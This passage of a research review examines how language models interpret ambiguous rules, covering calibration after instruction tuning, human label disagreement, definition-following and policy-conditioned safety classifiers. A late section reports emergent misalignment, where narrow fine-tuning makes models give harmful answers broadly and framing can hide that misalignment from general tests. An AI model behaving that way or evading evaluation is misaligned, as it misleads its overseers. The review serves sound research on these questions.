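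Other requests are hard to judge because a single principle is ambiguous. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model emphasized fairness and another emphasized market logic. The graders found that both had broken the instruction to take an "objective point of view". Either reply is defensible, because people disagree about whether an objective adviser would bring fairness into a question about prices. The rule's writers could settle this with a definition or an example, but they would have to take a side.

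In a third group, the models' replies differ but all comply with the rules. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, and some also suggested legal ways to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues count this as a lack of detail, because the document doesn't distinguish the better replies from the worse. But a clear rule can still leave people a choice. A ban on vehicles in a park leaves visitors free to decide what to do there, and that doesn't make it ambiguous. Whether OpenAI should add a rule here depends on whether it wants its models to behave alike.

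### Which rules a program can check

Giving some rules to an ordinary computer program avoids arguments over interpretation. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can compare the dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is "material". In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can tell these two kinds of condition apart. This matters for AI agents, which may have to satisfy thousands of rules that nobody has sorted in advance. If software wrongly sends a program the question of whether a conflict is material, the program may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice. The opposite mistake, sending the date comparison to a language model, only wastes money.

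Rhodes split rules into single conditions and asked Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to label each one "decidable" (a fixed procedure gives the exact answer) or "judgment". The models agreed almost perfectly on easy cases, but not on 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and from FINRA, which regulates American securities firms. GPT-4o labeled 41 of these decidable, and Llama labeled 145. On 73 conditions from the rules for a credit company's AI agent, GPT-4o labeled 62 decidable and Llama 48. Agent rules often look mechanical. For example, one forbids the agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent recorded.

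Rhodes then rewrote the instructions in two ways to check whether they were the problem. The first version changed only the style. The second added a four-step decision procedure, five boundary rules and eight worked examples. The table shows the share of contested conditions, meaning those on which the four models did not all agree.

| Conditions from | Original instructions | New style | Added detail |
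|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 65% | 59% | 34% |
| FINRA | 52% | 55% | 32% |
| Rules for the credit agent | 33% | 40% | 33% |

The detailed instructions reduced contested conditions by 30.9 points on the AI Act and 19.6 on FINRA. On the agent's rules, the total did not change because 12 conditions became contested and 12 others stopped being contested.

Rhodes concludes that the added detail made the models agree more often but less accurately. With that detail, the models newly agreed on 71 regulatory conditions. According to the reference labels, a program could check 53 of these, but the models put only 25 in that category. They were wrong on 30, and in 29 of those cases they asked for judgment where a program would do. They were right on 57.7% of these new agreements, compared with 88.8% of those they had reached without the extra detail.

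"Away from the answer" is too strong, because those two figures compare hard conditions with easy ones. On the same 71 conditions, the majority vote under the original instructions was right 49.3% of the time, so the detail improved accuracy a little. Even so, the majority vote did not beat a router that calls everything decidable, which would have been right 74.6% of the time. The models mostly agreed on the cautious answer, which is the less serious mistake.

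The more troubling result came when Rhodes replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct and changed nothing else. The models' new agreement was then right 75.9% of the time, and about a third of the conditions settled by at least one set of examples were settled by only one. People who write such instructions have no obvious way to know which set of good examples will work better.

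These accuracy figures depend on reference labels that another language model assigned. Rhodes checked the original disagreement against one person's sorting of 53 FINRA rules, and the models still disagreed on 34% of them, but that check did not cover the detailed instructions. Rhodes also concedes that "decidable" has borderline cases, so some conditions may have no right label.

### What more detailed wording can settle

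Much longer definitions have worked better elsewhere. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes documents written at Cisco, which sells AI security products, that each define one category of harmful content. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. With a one-paragraph definition, models from different companies disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 real conversations. With the full document, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 of every 1,000, a reduction by a factor of up to 57. All these rates are low because most of the conversations were harmless.

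People had more trouble applying the same documents. On a separate set of 392 test conversations, three trained models failed to agree unanimously about non-violent crime in 8.4% of cases, compared with 30.1% for three human annotators. The annotators tended to file a conversation under one category when several applied. Models also needed to be capable to follow the detail. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest in its family, disagreed with the others about ten times as often as the larger versions did.

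Cisco's result probably differs from Rhodes's because of who made the decisions. At Cisco, whenever models disagreed about a conversation, an AI system traced the dispute to a passage in the rules and drafted a change, which a person accepted or rejected. Each addition recorded a decision about a real case, such as whether criticism of a politician's work is harassment. Rhodes's instructions gave general guidance on a boundary, and the models had to extend it to obligations that nobody had ruled on. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different models and tasks.

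Adding detail to a policy can't fix a model that judges clear cases inconsistently, and added exceptions give it more text that can distract it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examined models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely, and changed the wording or order of the policy they applied. Depending on the model, 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases where the new wording meant the same as the old. One verdict that had stayed the same in every rerun reversed when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy.

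Removing every ambiguity from a rule is not always wise. Dong and colleagues point out that open wording lets a law adapt to technologies its drafters could not have foreseen. If a council lists the vehicles it bans, a model that treats the list as complete would let in a parcel robot that isn't on it, even if the council would have wanted to keep it out.

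## Instruction tuning and human disagreement

Suppose a council asks 100 people whether its ban on vehicles in parks covers electric scooters, and 60 say yes. A language model could answer yes every time, or it could answer yes with probability 0.6 to match the split among people. A park keeper who needs a single answer may prefer the model that always gives the majority's answer. A council that uses the model in place of a survey needs the 60–40 split, because a model that always answers yes would not show that 40 people disagreed.

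Researchers use the term "human label variation" for disagreement between annotators that comes from differences in interpretation rather than carelessness. Instruction tuning makes models more confident in their answers. It is less clear whether it also makes them worse at identifying which cases people disagree about.

### Calibration and the human split

Calibration depends on right answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups *N* answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

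error = Σ (answers in bin / *N*) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model is right on only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap for that bin is 0.2.

Agreement with people needs no answer key. If *p* is the distribution of people's answers and *q* the model's, the total variation distance is ½Σ|*p* − *q*|. Another common measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both distributions with their average, *m*:

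JSD = ½Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

Both measures are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Entropy, which He and colleagues used for panels of readers, describes the spread of a single distribution. It is 0.97 for a 60–40 split.

The table applies these measures to four invented models. Each model gives a single probability of yes across many questions on which 60% of people say yes. The calibration error treats the majority's answer as correct.

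| Model's probability of yes | Entropy | Total variation distance | JSD | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

The model that matches people exactly has a calibration error of 0.4, while the model that ignores the minority has a calibration error of zero. The last model has the same entropy as people but favors the opposite answer, so a model can be as uncertain as people are and still disagree with them.

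Researchers could instead mark each answer against that of one randomly chosen person. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 when 60% of people say yes would then be perfectly calibrated. But so would a model that gives 0.6 on two questions where 90% and 30% of people say yes, although it would be 30 points off on both.

### Base and tuned models compared

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers gave the models MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's.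 The table shows averages over the six models.

| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1, and the template added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The increase varied widely between models. Calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.062 to 0.384 in the smallest Gemma. In all three families, it rose more in the smaller model.

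Instruction tuning can also worsen calibration in languages that the tuning data probably leave out. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three small base models on public collections of example answers and tested them on two sets of translated exam questions, one in 29 languages and one in 42. On the 42-language set, tuning on one collection raised the calibration error of a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from 0.051 to 0.317, while its accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose and accuracy did not. Mistral 7B was an exception, as its average calibration error on the 29-language set fell slightly after tuning, from 0.150 to about 0.13.

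These tests have right answers, so they show that tuned models are too sure of facts, but they don't show how the models treat a borderline case like the scooter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether the same overconfidence occurs in more subjective tasks. The insurance scenarios are closer to the scooter case, and in four of six pairs the tuned model's probabilities fitted people's answers better than the base model's did. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) also compared base and tuned versions of six models, on questions about statistics of real populations. All did poorly, but every tuned model did at least as well as its base model. So a model can become worse calibrated without becoming less accurate about how a population divides.

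### Whether models hesitate where people do

Emotions are a good test of this, because people often read the same sentence differently. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people who could choose from 27 emotions and "neutral". GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each labelled every comment 40 times.

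The average divergence between the four chatbots' labels and people's was 0.45 to 0.59, compared with 0.30 for RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that others had trained on the same collection. The correlation between a model's entropy and the annotators' was 0.20 to 0.24 for the chatbots and 0.47 for RoBERTa, so the chatbots were only slightly more uncertain about the comments that divided people.

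Much of the gap comes from something other than uncertainty, the cause given in the title. Even on comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the four models' divergence was 0.31 to 0.56, against 0.10 for RoBERTa, because the models chose other labels. Three of the four, for instance, found disapproval far more often than people did. The divergence did grow as annotators disagreed more, but three to five people give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would split. The study also included no base models, so it can't show that tuning caused the gap.

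Models that grade other models' replies show a similarly weak link between the spread of their scores and the spread of human scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found a weak correlation for most qualities, such as helpfulness, and none for complexity and verbosity.

Models did better on a test that allowed a third answer. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and three annotators answered questions about court opinions by choosing one of two directions or "Unknown/Hard to Say". The less the annotators agreed, the less certain the models were. For most models, disagreements with an annotator usually arose because the annotator chose a direction and the model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say", which is the opposite of overconfidence. The third option may have helped, since a model that must choose between two directions can show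 doubt only through its probabilities.

### Cases chosen because people disagree

The largest body of evidence on disputed items comes from textual inference, in which people read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The ChaosNLI collection has 100 people's answers for each of more than 4,500 items. In one item, the first sentence says that someone could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the second is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), 69 people called this a contradiction and 31 chose "neither". The largest Llama 3.1 model also chose "neither", which is wrong under the official answer key.

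In 2023, Lee, An and Thorne's *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* tested instruction-following models, including versions of GPT-3, on this collection. On the 100 items with the most human disagreement, no model agreed with the majority more than 52% of the time. The paper also measured the distance between the models' and people's answer distributions, using the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence. The newest GPT-3 model was furthest from people, at 0.435, and Stable Vicuna was closest, at 0.189. But Stable Vicuna was uncertain about almost everything, and on one part of the full collection it did no better than guessing.

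Stable Vicuna's success follows from the choice of items, though Lee and colleagues call it a coincidence. Of every 100 people, 60 call the scooter a vehicle and 95 call a car one. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.5 for everything is off by 0.1 on the scooter and 0.45 on the car. A model that gives yes 0.95 for both is off by 0.35 on the scooter and exactly right on the car. If a test contains only scooters, the first model scores better, even though its answer never depends on the item.

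*Lost in Inference* tested six base models from the Llama and Mistral families. The larger ones were closer to people's distributions of answers, and two models that the researchers trained from scratch moved steadily closer as training went on. All of them were still much further from people than one group of people is from another. Some of the improvement must have come from learning the majority's answer, since that also brings a model's distribution closer to people's.

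Lee and colleagues tested no base models and *Lost in Inference* tested no tuned ones, so neither study shows how tuning affects verdicts on disputed items. The evidence suggests that base models look less certain, but not that they identify more accurately where people disagree, and the insurance results are weak evidence against this.

To test this directly, researchers would give the same pairs of base and tuned models both disputed and undisputed items, then raise each tuned model's temperature until its average entropy equalled the base model's. If the two models' answers were then equally close to people's, tuning would only have exaggerated the model's leanings. If the base model's answers were still closer, tuning would have removed information about which cases divide people.

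### Why tuning makes models surer

One likely cause is training on a single answer per question. In supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, the model sees an example answer and the training lowers −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives that answer. If the examples include all 100 people's answers about the scooter, the average loss is

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

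which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. If they include only the majority's yes, the loss is −log *q*, which keeps falling until *q* reaches 1. Huang and colleagues' multilingual experiments used only this stage of training, and calibration usually got worse, so later stages are not needed to produce the effect.

Preference training can add to it. If 60% of raters prefer a yes, the formula for scoring replies gives yes a score only 0.41 higher than no. But reinforcement learning looks for the highest score, and a model gets that by always saying yes. Developers limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of weight λ, the best probabilities are proportional to

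starting probability × exp(score / λ)

A model that starts at 60% yes ends at 69% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 0.1. The model can therefore give the same answer almost every time even when only a modest majority of raters chose it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Leng and others, who found that scoring models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct.

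The chat format contributes less, accounting for about a sixth of the total rise in calibration error in the six pairs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues traced part of the problem to what they call "ownership bias". They showed models the same answer either as the model's own reply or inside the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 also showed the bias. Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to get a better estimate, though models' confidence in the four options of a question still added up to well over 100%.

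### Restoring the spread of answers

Fine-tuning normally gives the example answer a target probability of 1. Label smoothing instead gives it 1 − β, then divides β evenly among all *K* possible answers, including the example answer. With two options and β at 0.1, the targets are 0.95 for the example answer and 0.05 for the other. In the multilingual study, this cut the tuned Gemma model's calibration error from 0.317 to 0.044 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), Huang, Lu and Zeng found much smaller benefits for Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters than for one with eight billion.

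Smoothing is a remedy for overconfidence about facts, but it treats every question alike, so it can't teach a model that people agree about cars and disagree about scooters. In a language model, it also spreads the extra probability over every token in the vocabulary, so almost none goes to "no".

Training on several human answers addresses disagreement directly. *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) used about 40 people's guesses of the next word at each of 2,687 points in short texts. The table shows the total variation distance between these guesses and those of the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B after different kinds of training.

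| Training | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| The word that actually came next | 0.81 |
| The most common human guess | 0.56 |
| All the human guesses | 0.50 |
| One half of the people against the other half | 0.44 |

Training on all the guesses worked best, but training on only the most common guess produced about four-fifths of the gain, so most of the original gap did not come from a failure to reproduce disagreement. The training also made Mistral worse at factual questions with one right answer. A developer would have to separate those questions from ones on which people disagree, which is difficult when a rule has both clear and borderline cases.

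Reasoning before answering doesn't replace such training. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on the three parts of ChaosNLI. Reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the distribution of people's answers in 19 of 21 comparisons, though usually by little. The researchers then gave each model reasoning written by other models. On one part of the collection, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence from people, which depended mostly on which model was answering. The reasoning largely determined which answer a model ranked first, but had little effect on how much probability the model gave the other answers.

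Another approach is to ask the model what percentage of people would say yes. A model that always answers yes about the scooter may still correctly estimate that 40% of people disagree. Engel and McAdams got their best match with people from a similar prompt. This differs from asking a model how confident it is that an answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this stated confidence remained worse calibrated in tuned models than in base ones. Ni and colleagues compared asking for the share of annotators who would say yes with sampling the model's answer repeatedly. According to Inoshita and colleagues, that study found that models generally struggle to predict human disagreement.

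Researchers can also correct a model's percentages with human data. Inoshita and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each emotion, which reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3. Every corrected model remained far behind RoBERTa. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used answers from two collections of survey data to correct models' probabilities on a third. On one such test, four Llama models had agreement scores of 73 to 84 before the correction and 82 to 85 after it. The 70-billion-parameter models gained most, and the one-billion-parameter model, which started almost level with the best, gained nothing. Since models of such different sizes ended up with nearly the same score, much of the agreement after correction probably came from the human answers.

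## Fine-tuning that moves a concept's boundary

A discussion site may want a model to remove harassment but define it more narrowly than most people do. The site's owners can put their definition in the prompt or fine-tune the model on messages they have labelled. If the model then removes fewer messages, the reason may be that it needs a more serious case before it applies the word, that it looks at different features of a message, or that it has learned to apply a written definition instead of its own habit.

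Suppose someone sends either a mild or a harsh message, either once or ten times. The invented figures below show how often a model calls each case harassment when the prompt doesn't define the term.

| Message | Before training | Threshold moved | Features changed | Learned to follow definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, sent once | 10% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Harsh, sent once | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
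| Mild, sent ten times | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Harsh, sent ten times | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

Moving the threshold divides the odds of a yes by nine for every message and leaves the order of the messages unchanged. In the model whose features changed, all the weight that was on harshness has moved to repetition. Both changes lower the probability of a yes for the harsh message sent once from 50% to 10%. The mild message sent ten times shows which change occurred, because its probability falls to 10% if the threshold moved and rises to 90% if the features changed. The greater confidence that instruction tuning brings would instead push the 10% and 90% figures further apart and leave 50% where it was.

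The model that learned to follow definitions answers as it did before fine-tuning unless the prompt supplies a definition. If that definition counts only repeated messages as harassment, the model will call both repeated messages harassment and clear the other two. The model whose features changed would give nearly the same verdicts, so researchers need a definition that contradicts the first to tell the models apart, such as one that counts only harsh messages, even those sent once. The model that follows definitions will then clear the mild message sent ten times, while the model that relies on repetition will still call it harassment.

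When the owners change their rule, they only need to give the new text to a model that follows definitions, but they have to retrain a model that doesn't.

### When a word covers less than people expect

Contracts and policies often stipulate their own meaning for a word. Suppose the site defines harassment as messages that continue after the recipient has asked the sender to stop. A single cruel message is then not harassment, although most people would say it is. A model that falls back on the ordinary meaning will delete the message and cite a policy that allows such messages. But the model still needs the ordinary meanings of "continue" and "asked" to apply the definition.

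Some recent models nearly always follow a new meaning stated in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 human-written items that each give a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%.

Contracts were harder. One contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered that the distributor must report a similar name that was not in the exhibit, and corrected itself when it saw the definition. Over 1,500 contract questions, it made 320 errors without the definitions. Adding the definitions fixed 163 of those errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the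 test, because models drafted the answer keys. One of the researchers checked 27 questions from the whole study, a sample that deliberately included many doubtful ones, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source.

Language models are most likely to misread a redefined word when it looks familiar and the definition is missing. Wu and Xiao made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then tested DeepSeek V4 Flash without the definitions. It got 44% of questions wrong when they used common words with new meanings, 25% when they used invented words, and 15% when they used words normally. On a larger set of these questions, giving the model the source's definitions raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%, while giving it explanations it had written from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 71%.

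Older models often kept to a label's usual meaning even when the prompt defined it differently. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the definitions of labels, so that "hate speech" might carry the definition of "normal". On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, GPT-4's average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 on hate speech and from 0.83 to 0.74 on textual inference. If answers were scored against the original labels, as one of the paper's examples implies, a model that applied every swapped definition correctly would average about −0.2 on three equally common labels. GPT-4's 0.74 on textual inference would then mean that it mostly ignored the swap, although the paper's introduction treats such drops as evidence that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive.

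A model that becomes more accurate after fine-tuning may still not be using the stated definition. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested small open models on codebooks, the documents in which political scientists define their categories. Projects define categories differently. One counts rallies in support of a policy as protests, and another excludes them. The untuned models did worse when the researchers swapped the category names or replaced them with uninformative ones, so the models were relying partly on the names. Training on 20,978 labelled reports of political violence in Pakistan raised Mistral 7B's F1 from 0.53 to 0.82. But every training example contained the same codebook, so the model could have learned the coders' habits without using it. Repeating the name swap after training would test this.

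Safety may be an especially hard case, because developers train models so heavily on what counts as unsafe. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as judges of whether users' requests were safe. Explaining slang and events from after July 2024 raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average. But the judges were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned, such as one that doesn't count sexual content as unsafe.

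Models can also adopt a supplied meaning too readily. In the translation experiments from *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models often used a supplied definition even when the instructions told them to ignore it. Changing "means" to "may mean" reduced how often they used it from 75% to 57%.

### Training on contradictory policies

According to *SingGuard* (2026), putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will adapt its judgment. Several groups have therefore trained classifiers on the same content under different policies, so a classifier can't succeed by learning one fixed verdict for each item.

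CoPE is a nine-billion-parameter classifier of this kind, built on Google's Gemma 2. It takes a policy and a message and outputs 1 or 0. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) call their training method "contradictory example training". For each of seven kinds of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some kinds, they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. They then labelled the same messages under every version.

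If a message breaks half of the policies, a model that doesn't read the policy can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5. The method depends on how many labels change between policies. If two policies disagree on only 5% of messages, a model that ignores both can still be right 97.5% of the time.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on messages and policy versions they had not used in training. The table shows F1 for five of the seven kinds of harm.

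| Kind of harm | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

On harassment, GPT-4o never flagged an allowed message, but it caught only 17% of the prohibited ones. This would happen if its threshold for flagging was higher than the policies required or if it attended to the wrong features, and F1 can't distinguish the two. CoPE's weakest result was also on harassment, where 31% of the messages it flagged were allowed.

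The researchers made the unseen policies from the same seven starting policies as the training ones, so the results show that CoPE can handle new versions of a familiar policy, but not how it would handle a policy on a new subject. On Ethos, a hate speech collection made by other researchers, CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84%. The comparison also leaves out the untuned Gemma 2, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

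The training also avoided borderline cases as far as possible. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 applied two wordings of each policy to the same messages, and the team revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed closely. People mainly checked the messages whose labels differed, so any misreading the tool made under both wordings could be kept as a correct answer. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that highly subjective categories may not be clear enough for the method. CoPE learned to apply sharp definitions, and its tests can't show what it does when a definition doesn't settle a case.

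OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, to reason from a supplied policy before labelling a text. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI fine-tuned to make it and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. Accuracy on individual policies would be higher. For example, if each text came with five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean 86% accuracy per policy, and 32.5% would mean 80%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or report separate results for policies the models had not seen in training. It also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands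 of good labels for one policy can still do better.

The clearest evidence on unseen policies comes from images. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a test of 2,000 questions about 265 images, nearly all of which break some policies and satisfy others. A medical photograph that shows nudity, for example, is acceptable under a policy for medical education but not under one for family sites. Their training method scores the same image under a policy that blocks it, *q*⁺, and one that allows it, *q*⁻, and penalises the model by

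max(0, *m* − [*s*(*q*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻)])

Here *s* is the model's score for "unsafe" and *m* is the required gap. With a gap of 1, scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.7. If the model ignores the policy, the two scores are equal and the penalty is always 1.

The table compares accuracy on the kinds of policy used in training with accuracy on 12 held-out policies. The flip score counts only the cases where a model correctly changes its verdict when the policy changes but the image doesn't.

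| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Flip score, familiar | Flip score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untuned | 54.5 | 50.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |

PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues built from Qwen, lost 16 points of accuracy on the held-out policies and fell behind Gemini, so part of what it had learned was probably specific to the training policies. But it kept nearly all of its ability to change a verdict when the policy changed, an ability that the untuned Qwen model lacked.

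### Effects far from the training examples

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions were harmful. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the effect spreads, because the researchers chose those 48 questions before seeing any answers. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

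Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports can have the same effect, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). The paper also cites an argument that models learn the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The misalignment spreads unevenly, however (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026), so a few test questions can easily miss it.

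These results concern a model's behaviour in general, not which items it puts in a category. A model that gives risky financial advice may still call that advice risky when asked to classify it. The experiments on codebooks, CoPE and images do measure which items a model puts in a category, but only for the categories that the researchers trained.

OpenAI also tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, a use it advises against. On requests involving threatening harassment, the share of acceptable replies fell from 83.2% for the larger original model to 76.7% for its policy-trained version. On requests involving personal data, it rose from 88.8% to 92.5%. Training a model to label content therefore seems to have slightly changed how it replies to users, though OpenAI's report gives no margins of error for these figures.

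The security-course result suggests that the discussion site's owners could include their definition with every training example as a precaution. The definition would explain the unusual labels, so the model may be less likely to change its general idea of harassment. No experiment described here tested this. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes findings that similar framing can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it in place on prompts that resemble the training examples, so the owners would have to test the model with and without their definition.

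### Tracing a boundary before and after training

Researchers do not seem to have compared where one model draws the boundary of a vague word before and after fine-tuning. The nearest study is *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026), which compares models' internal representations of documents that experts had sorted into categories. After fine-tuning, the remaining uncertainty lay mostly between categories that the experts treated as neighbours. This shows how training changes a model's representations of documents, but not whether the model would judge a borderline message differently.

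A direct test could use messages that range in small steps from friendly to threatening. Each message would have versions that differ in how often the sender wrote and whether the recipient had asked the sender to stop. Researchers would ask the model about each version many times in separate conversations, with no definition, with the site's narrow definition and with a contradictory one. They would then fine-tune the model on other messages, labelled under the narrow definition, and repeat every question. With 100 answers per message, two rates near 50% can differ by about 14 points by chance, so detecting a small shift would take many messages or many more answers.

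The test would also need a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same messages with ordinary labels, to show which changes come from fine-tuning itself. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite work in which changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, changed a moderation model's verdicts. Researchers would therefore have to repeat each kind of training several times.

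To find out how far the change spreads, researchers could ask the model about related words such as "bullying" and "threat", and about unrelated ones such as "tall". If "bullying" narrowed along with "harassment" but "tall" did not change, training would have changed a group of related concepts. If the verdicts on "tall" also changed, the cause would more likely be a general change in how the model answers. People would also have to judge the same messages to show whether the boundary had moved away from ordinary use.
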